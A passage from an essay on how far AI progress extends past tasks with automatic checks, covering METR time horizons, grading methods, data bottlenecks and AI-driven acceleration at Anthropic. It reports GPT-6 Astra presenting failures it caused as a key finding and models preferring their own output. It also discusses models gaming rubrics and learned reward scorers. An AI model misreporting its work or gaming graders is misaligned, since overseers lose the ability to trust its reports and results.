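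*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), also from Quanta, attributes the entire increase in the record rank from 29 to 32 to AI-assisted searches using a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and more records can't settle the question, because no finite list of curves can show that a limit exists or that it doesn't.

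A program could check the answer, because the question is precise enough for Lean. The difficulty is that an incomplete proof about all curves may get no score, which leaves a model no smaller successes to learn from. A search for curves, by contrast, gives a useful score throughout, since rank 30 is better than rank 29. The Riemann proof shows that AI can sometimes find a proof without such intermediate scores, though in that case it had a guide.

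### Software tasks that take a person a week

In software, the best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would take to complete it. METR gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve for how its success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple version, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

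where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 12 hours and β equal to 1, the model would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, so the model itself may finish a 12-hour task much faster, or fail at it much faster.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the longest time horizon, meaning the length of task a model can complete measured by how long it takes a person, would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the leading model's successor, Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models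 could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

These numbers are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long those take humans instead of measuring it. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

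The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth less impressive than it looked, but not the recent growth, which is in the range where longer tasks are harder.

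A bigger limitation is that METR can compare people with models only on tasks that have complete instructions and a way to score the result, and much of a software engineer's week goes to tasks that have neither. Faisal reports that the same models still fall short of people when the work needs judgment and has no checkable answer.

Even the checkable parts of mathematics and software don't advance at the same pace. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, with separate versions for the two fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set the mathematics record with 170 but scored 164 on software, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

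### The rest of an engineer's job

Writing code to a specification is one of several things software engineers do. For a website that sells theatre tickets, the work might divide like this:

| Work | Example | What a program can check | What it can't easily check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to a specification | Add refunds under stated rules | Whether refunds follow the rules | Cases the tests leave out |
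| Deciding what to build | Choose between refunds and exchanges | Which option sells more in a trial | Whether a third idea would have been better |
| Designing for maintenance | Choose how to store seats and prices | Speed, and whether today's tests pass | The cost of changes nobody has requested yet |
| Running the system | Restore sales after a crash | Whether the site is working again | Whether the repair will survive the next rush |

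Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, make a similar division in *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025). They write that a change to a program is easy to grade when a thorough set of tests exists. They consider it far harder to grade whether a model understood a customer who couldn't fully describe what they wanted, whether its code will be easy to maintain, or whether it avoided "trapdoor decisions", early choices that are very hard to reverse. For example, a theatre's ticket site that can store only one price per seat may pass every test, but be hard to change when the theatre wants to offer student discounts.

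Erdil and colleagues see this mainly as a shortage of training data. They expect developers to start by training models on recordings of professionals at work, so that the models succeed often enough to earn some reward, and then to use reinforcement learning in much more realistic environments. When they wrote in May 2025, most environments lacked ordinary tools and did not let a model work with more than two others. They argue that in varied enough environments, models would learn general skills and could eventually keep learning on the job, as people do.

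Their company makes the environments that this plan requires, so they have a commercial reason to find it convincing. But the plan suggests how some entries in the table's last column could move to the column before it. To test whether a design is easy to maintain, a developer could have other models add twenty features to it and count how many old functions break. This would cost far more than running a set of tests, and someone would have to guess which features customers will want. Deciding what to build is harder to simulate, because the simulated customers' preferences would have to match those of real customers.

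Erdil and colleagues also predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without eliminating most software jobs, and this is roughly what happened at Anthropic. They point to compilers, which translate engineers' code into instructions a chip can run. Compilers already produce nearly all machine code, and software employment kept growing. They define full automation as the point when technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise. That would require an AI that can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer, including planning and coordinating with other teams. They therefore suggest that software engineering may be one of the first white-collar jobs to be partly automated and one of the last to be fully automated.

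### Automating a field and automating its checkable part

The claim that AI has automated mathematics could mean that AI can prove a large share of the statements people give it, or that it can do everything mathematicians do. The first is quickly becoming true. There is little evidence for or against the second, partly because the rest of mathematicians' work is as hard to test AI on as it is to train AI on. Reports that AI writes most of a company's code are ambiguous in the same way.

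The part of the work that can be checked can grow, as it did in mathematics when people spent years writing definitions and theorems into Mathlib. Software teams can also extend their checks if they do similar preparation.

The work that AI has not automated holds back software more than mathematics. Once a theorem has a checked proof, mathematicians can rely on it forever, even if nobody understands why it is true. But a program has to change when customers' needs, the law or other software change, and a design that nobody understands becomes a problem when someone needs to alter it.

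## How far the gains reach tasks without an automatic check

Most paid work has neither a proof checker nor a set of tests. In 2025 Toner wrote that AI's progress on such work would depend on where else developers can grade answers automatically and on how much training on graded tasks improves performance on the rest. A good result on either would be enough for rapid progress. Developers can train models directly on legal advice or management if they can build automatic checks for such work, and they don't need the checks if skill at mathematics carries over to it.

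A new check is also useful after training, because a user can run the model many times and use the check to pick the best result. Toner's example is o3, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 88% on a difficult set of puzzles after making 1,024 attempts at each. OpenAI didn't disclose how it chose which attempt to submit.

### Substitutes for an automatic check

The simplest substitute for an automatic check is to have another AI model grade the work. This can work even when the grader couldn't have done the task itself. Toner, a self-described terrible designer, can still tell a professional logo from an amateur one. But a model's grade for a legal analysis may not match the quality of the analysis, and developers can only find out by trying.

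A rubric narrows the judge's job to a list of specific criteria. For a letter advising a tenant, the criteria might include stating the correct notice period and not promising an outcome. The judge marks each criterion, and a program adds up the marks to make a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used this method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) to train a small model on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, it scored up to about 30% higher than a model trained with a judge that gave a single overall mark. An AI model also grades HealthBench, using criteria that doctors wrote, so the result shows that the trained model learned to satisfy rubrics, but not how much better its advice was.

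Rubrics fail when something important isn't on the list. A letter can meet every criterion and still be useless to the tenant, and a model in training will find such letters if they are easier to write than good ones. The judge can also be wrong about individual items. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), AI agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's for twelve weeks, and they checked reliably when they could run the code behind a study. An AI reviewer is less trustworthy when it has nothing to run. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the automated paper reviewer it tested "cannot be trusted in isolation". Model judges therefore seem to work best where a program could already do part of the checking.

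Learned reward models, which developers train on people's preferences, have a different weakness. They work at first and then stop working. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller ones to imitate its ratings, and used the imitators to choose or train a language model's answers. The imitators' scores kept rising. The large model's score rose too, but then it fell. When the imitator picked the best of many attempts, the large model's score followed roughly

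R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α is how quickly they improve at first, and β is how quickly the learned scorer's mistakes accumulate. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. A developer can therefore train against a learned scorer for a while, but not for as long as against Lean.

In a simulated workplace with, for example, an inbox, a calendar and a set of accounts, a program can check what the model did rather than what it wrote, such as whether it paid the right invoice. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, during which they had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but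 13 models completed fewer than 20%. ORGWorld is a test, but developers can train models in similar environments. Simulated colleagues only behave in ways their builder thought of, so a model might learn to deal with them and still fail with a real customer who agrees to something without meaning it.

The last substitute for an automatic check is to wait for the outcome. Toner suggests that users could tick a box when an agent succeeds, which would generate a huge amount of data if enough people used agents. In forecasting, developers can avoid the wait by training on questions whose answers have recently become known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), using questions from a prediction market. A model with 14 billion parameters learned to match or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1, and its bets in a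 simulated market returned more than 10%.

This works because a forecast doesn't affect an election's result, whereas a manager's decision changes the outcome. A simpler problem with the tick box is that users may tick it before they discover the mistake.

### Whether skill at mathematics and code carries over

Some of the gains clearly reach tasks without an automatic check. Toner points out that even before reasoning models, adding code to a model's training text improved its logical reasoning on problems unrelated to code. Habits such as noticing an error and going back, or splitting a problem into parts, should also be useful almost anywhere.

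Controlled experiments have had mixed results. Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open models for *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics gained little elsewhere. They then trained the same base model in two ways, using only mathematics problems. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while the version trained to imitate worked solutions often became worse at general tasks. So the existing models may have gained little elsewhere partly because of how developers had trained them. However, this experiment used only one model of modest size, and more than a year later Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) still describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as fairly limited.

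Tests of finished products can measure how far AI has progressed at tasks without an automatic check, but they can't show whether that progress came from training on tasks that have one, because companies reveal little about what they trained on. Toner, for instance, was unsure whether OpenAI's Deep Research was good at web research because of its training in mathematics and code or because OpenAI had found a way to grade web research.

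AI agents are improving quickly at office work, though from a low level. The Remote Labor Index tests them on whole freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard in October 2025, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the submissions rejected in the first round were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

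*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests AI models in law, finance, chip design, biology and several other fields. The best model scored 12% when the test came out in November. The test covers fields where its makers expect frontier AI to be most valuable and leaves out government and real estate, so the score isn't an estimate for the whole economy. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. This would be surprising if skill at code were the main source of skill at everything else.

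Research planning shows a split like the one in mathematics between proving theorems and choosing which ones to prove. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI's research plans with a leading political scientist's published work. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Writing has improved more slowly. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from supplied data, then gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The article still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again. There was also no obvious trend in writing quality to extrapolate, because nobody can measure good writing well enough to train models steadily towards it.

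Mollick (2026) is more impressed, and argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI is now "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. Mollick finds the remaining gaps harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. The claim excludes most jobs, because they involve more than using a computer.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

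Epoch AI tests more directly whether AI can do a job by giving it the organisation's own work and marking the result as if an employee had done it. The February article describes a first attempt, in which AI failed all three tasks, although models had by then matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round that followed in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. People marked the results against rubrics for what Epoch AI expects of its staff.

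In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric's requirements. Even so, Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every submission. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

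GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. All the code may have worked, and an automatic test would have passed it. In a design task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's style and still produced a chart too crowded to read.

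*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six recent models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who used such a model as a judge in training would reward the faults it couldn't detect.

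Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not predict the 17-point difference between the two models. This is probably partly because most of them are graded automatically. Fable's rise from 65% to 82% between versions is also large, if the two rounds are comparable.

The test is biased towards tasks AI can't do, because Epoch AI removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work. A test that drops the tasks AI has learned to do will understate its progress. The test also comes from a single small organisation, whose work is mostly research. But work that scores 82% would be a nuisance in most offices, because somebody would have to check all of it to find the missing 18%.

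### Whether long software projects are easy to check

The line between code, which a program can check, and other work, which it can't, is less clear in long software projects, because tests don't cover ease of maintenance or the choice of what to build. One of Epoch AI's tasks in February was to rebuild a website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quickly produced a site that ran and looked good, but many of the site's predictions were far from the original's.

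Automatic checks cover only part of software engineering, which is a better reason to doubt that the field is nearly automated than to expect law to follow soon. Models now finish some software tasks that take a person a week, so developers have evidently made progress despite incomplete checks, and their methods might also work for a legal brief or a marketing plan. But the software tasks came with full instructions and a way to score the result. Software also lets a model check part of its work and start over, which a negotiation, for example, does not.

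In February 2025, Matthew Barnett's *The promise of reasoning models* predicted rapid progress in mathematics and programming because work in those fields is easy to check, and said AI might exceed human ability there in the near future. Barnett expected slower progress in areas like video editing and general robotics, and thought most economically valuable tasks would remain difficult to automate. These predictions can be compared with later events to test the broader contrast between tasks with and without an automatic check.

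Barnett was right about mathematics, where AI has since solved problems that nobody had been able to solve. His prediction of slower progress elsewhere has mostly held too. Patel still can't hand over video editing to AI, and Erdil expects robots to start folding laundry at human speed next year. In July, AI still failed more than four-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which include video work. But its success rate on the index had risen more than sixfold in about nine months. Another rise of that size would bring it to about 100%, so slower progress may mean a delay of only a couple of years.

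### Data as a constraint

Barnett's explanation was partly that many valuable tasks depend on skills missing from training data. Today's models need far more examples to learn such a skill than a person does, and they seem to learn poorly from their own experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that models struggle to improve with practice at a complex board game used as a benchmark.

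Forethought, a research organisation, divides the problem into three:

- **Quantity:** a developer needs more data of a kind it already has, such as more coding problems of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** the data should show the same skill at a higher level, for example through an expert's step-by-step solutions.
- **Coverage:** the skill is missing altogether. A developer may have thousands of finished spreadsheets and no record of how anyone built them.

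Forethought thinks data shortages are most likely to cause a serious delay before AI can match people at AI research. Code is plentiful, but there is much less data showing good judgment about which experiment to run. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

After that point, Forethought expects data to slow progress without stopping it. Developers now improve data quality largely by paying experts, which gets harder once models are better than the experts. AI will also invent methods that no human has written about. Today's models learned existing methods from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, and a few papers on a new method wouldn't adequately replace these. In a software-only acceleration, AI improves AI through better methods without a matching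 growth in chips. The author would be surprised if these data problems made such an acceleration take more than twice as long.

In the final stage, AI learns everyone else's job. A thousand people in an occupation who recorded their work for four months would produce over 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year, but this assumes that automated AI research has already produced models that learn from as little data as people do. Companies might refuse to share their records, which often give them an advantage over competitors, and AI vendors currently win customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought suggests exclusive deals, in which a model trained on a firm's data works only for that firm. These would protect the firm's advantage, but AI would learn more slowly than it would from pooled data.

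I would put most weight on what Forethought concedes about the first stage, since that is the stage AI is in.

### When investment reaches the tasks with little data

Whether anyone collects the missing data depends partly on what it is worth. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which doing a task generates the data that improves its automation, as driving does for self-driving cars. The productivity of machines at task i is

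ψᵢ = fᵢ × Dᵢ^η

where Dᵢ is the amount of data, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to data diminish. If η is 0.5, a task needs four times as much data to double productivity. The factor fᵢ differs between tasks. It can be higher for tasks that are easy to verify, because each unit of work then yields more usable data.

The market divides machines among automated tasks in proportion to ψᵢ^(σ−1), where ψᵢ is how productive machines are at task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and the exponent is negative, so the tasks where machines are less productive get more of them. If σ is above 1, machines go mainly to the tasks where they are more productive, which are those that already have plenty of data.

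Suppose η is 0.5 and one automated task has 16 times as much data as another but is otherwise identical, which makes machines four times as productive at it. For each unit that goes to the data-poor task, the data-rich task then gets:

| σ | Machines | New data | Relative gap in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Narrows |
| 1.5 | 2 | 8 | Narrows |
| 3 | 16 | 64 | Widens |

In the middle row, the data-rich task gets more machines, but the gap still narrows because its 8-fold lead in new data is smaller than the 16-fold lead it started with. Machines eventually take over every task if σ is at most 1/η, which is 2 here. If σ is higher, investment can keep going to the same few data-rich tasks, and automation may remain partial.

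In the model, data from one task may help with another, as when practice at mathematics improves general reasoning. If a chain of such links connects all tasks, all of them are eventually automated, whatever the value of σ, but a tightly linked group of data-rich sectors can be automated well before the rest of the economy. Automation also slows as it nears completion. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the one before.

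Markets also misdirect the effort somewhat, because a firm ignores the value its data will later have for others. Farboodi and colleagues find that a planner would initially put more machines into data-poor tasks than the market does when σ is at or below 1/η, and fewer when σ is above it.

The model rests on the strong assumption that productivity rises in step with the fall in AI's prediction error. It also applies less well to tasks that AI can't yet do at all, because automation generates no data on them as a by-product. Companies have to pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce that data. Farboodi and colleagues think this may be a problem only at the start.

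For now, financial incentives are strongest for the tasks where AI is already furthest ahead. Epoch AI reported in a February article that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Total pay is therefore about nine times as large for software, which is also easier to check. An AI company has little reason to spend heavily on training data for writing until poor writing starts to limit what its customers can do with the code.

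## Whether automated AI research removes the limits

For now, people build the automatic checks and collect the missing data for one kind of work at a time. AI that could do AI research as well as the best people in the field might take over this work, or find learning methods that need far fewer examples. An AI company would then have to automate only AI research, and other occupations could follow fairly quickly. How soon this could happen depends a lot on how much of AI research a program can check.

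### The case that AI research is checkable

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, or AI that is better than people at everything, was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Automated research would then produce as much progress in a single year as the whole advance from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to GPT-6. With that progress, AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

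The argument starts from mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest on well-posed problems. In AI research a method only has to work, and a company can test it by training a model. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many researchers already knew about attention, a technique that lets a model connect distant parts of a text and process them in parallel. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that knew every neighbouring field and kept trying combinations might have done so. But it is much easier to see how to get to the transformer now than it was in 2015, when many other ideas also looked promising.

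The most useful check in AI research is prediction loss. Researchers hold back some text from training and measure how much probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A language model's loss on a text is the average, over all its tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 25%, the loss is about 1.39, and at 50% it is about 0.69. Calculating the loss requires no human judgment. To compare two training methods, researchers can train two small models with the same amount of computation and compare their losses. They can also measure training speed by how much computation each method needs to reach a given loss.

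Small training runs can be misleading, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. A small run could miss the benefit of those changes, and a company can't repeat its largest runs thousands of times.

Cindy Wu objects to Patel's argument on other grounds. A system can optimize a measure only after somebody has defined it, and Wu says that turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Building general AI also takes data and practice environments, and Wu thinks Patel too readily assumes that AI will supply them.

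Patel replied that progress in pretraining, the first stage of learning from text, means lower loss on unseen text. Other measures don't depend on the training method. Examples are how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and how fast it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. Patel also expects real advances to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at writing text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

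Patel cites an experiment with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in law or medicine, so automated researchers could presumably do it too.

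This answer is good for pretraining but weaker for skills that text doesn't record. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI companies have no data for practising most tasks, so automated researchers would improve benchmark scores and little else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Part of Reed's evidence is that software maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Reed adds that some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until somebody acts. Reed also argues that researchers couldn't compare methods for learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to learn from.

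Patel's video-game test partly addresses this, because an unfamiliar game is a new problem with a clear score. Nobody knows how well a model's speed at learning games would predict its speed at learning to negotiate. But if automated research produced a model that learned from as little experience as a person, the missing data would matter much less. The model could learn a job the way a new employee does, and the problem Reed raises would delay it by about the length of an apprenticeship.

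### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures for benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train a model), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR and that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

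Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust its judgment on the points that matter most.

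METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the index in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
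| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. METR offers two explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which could exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

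Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. If the contributions of different causes simply add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

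The index contains mostly tasks with clear answers, so the assessment can't settle Wu's or Reed's objection. Progress may double on tasks a program can check but increase much less on other tasks, which is the assessment's main weakness as evidence for Patel's forecast. The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of research speed several analysts use, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

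Anthropic's safety threshold for this kind of acceleration is met if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that METR's findings suggest it already has. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted material. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

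### How much faster researchers have to work

To double the pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt proposes this rule in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here is the speed at which researchers do everything, including reading, thinking and holding meetings. Compute is the computing power available for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. Labour's exponent is 0.55, so doubling progress by increasing labour alone takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour.

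This covers only software progress, meaning better methods and data. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. By the formula, that takes about 5.3 times as much labour (2.5^(1/0.55) ≈ 5.3).

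Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents, and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The choice makes a big difference:

| Exponent on labour | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 21 times |

Cotra uses an exponent of 0.5 and assumes that software progress has to be two to three times as fast. Squaring these figures gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. If research effort had to grow fourfold a year to maintain the old pace, it would have to grow sixteenfold a year to maintain twice that pace. If staff and computing power kept growing as before, AI would have to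 supply another factor of four every year, on top of the initial speed-up.

Working ten times as fast is far more valuable than having ten times the staff, because a larger staff has to coordinate and can't finish ten days of work in one day if each step depends on the last. Cotra compares working at this speed to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. According to Cotra, Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

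Other estimates are much lower. Greenblatt's best guess for Mythos Preview was a speed-up of about 1.55 times, which would raise overall progress by only about 18%. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in July that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that lines of code were as valuable as before, even though eight times as many were merged, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's analysis. By Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold speed-up would nearly triple overall progress, well above METR's central estimate. So the employees may be overestimating the speed-up, or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may already have offset part of the gain.

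### How much of the credit belongs to computing power

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI itself accounts for less than half of the speed-up. When researchers can produce more ideas, each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a company has a reason to buy more chips or move them from other uses. If chips still cost the same and AI multiplies labour by K, Greenblatt's formula implies that the company should also multiply its research compute by K.

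If AI doubles labour while research compute stays the same, software progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling research compute as well adds another factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, so the two together double progress. On a logarithmic scale, AI therefore accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR attributed to AI in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with METR's remaining 20% unexplained.

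METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "no longer bottlenecked on code" and now needs only ideas and compute. If many researchers are in that position, more compute would help a lot.

Tadepalli assumes that the price of chips doesn't rise as Anthropic uses more of them, and concedes that this is probably false. But for AI to account for the full 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute used. If the explanation were instead that Anthropic was slow to move its chips, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which seems unlikely when its compute is so scarce.

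Part of this disagreement is about what to credit to AI. Without AI, Anthropic would have had little reason to add so much research compute, so METR can reasonably credit AI with both effects. But a forecast of what AI could achieve without more chips should count only the first. By that standard, Tadepalli's question is more useful, because no company can add chips as fast as it can copy an AI researcher.

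Greenblatt's formula may also overstate the effect of labour when the increase is very large. It assumes labour can make up for a lack of compute indefinitely, so 1,000 times the labour gives about 45 times the progress with the same chips. If the two are harder to substitute for each other, progress has a ceiling. With the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45 but an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5, unlimited labour raises progress by a factor of at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2. Both versions fit a modest speed-up reasonably well. Greenblatt trusts the formula for increases up to about thirtyfold, but automated research might go far beyond that.

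### AI researchers working without human direction

METR measured what people and AI achieve together. Other tests ask AI to do the research alone, with much worse results.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a trial in which two models tried to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they hadn't seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they had already seen the human method.

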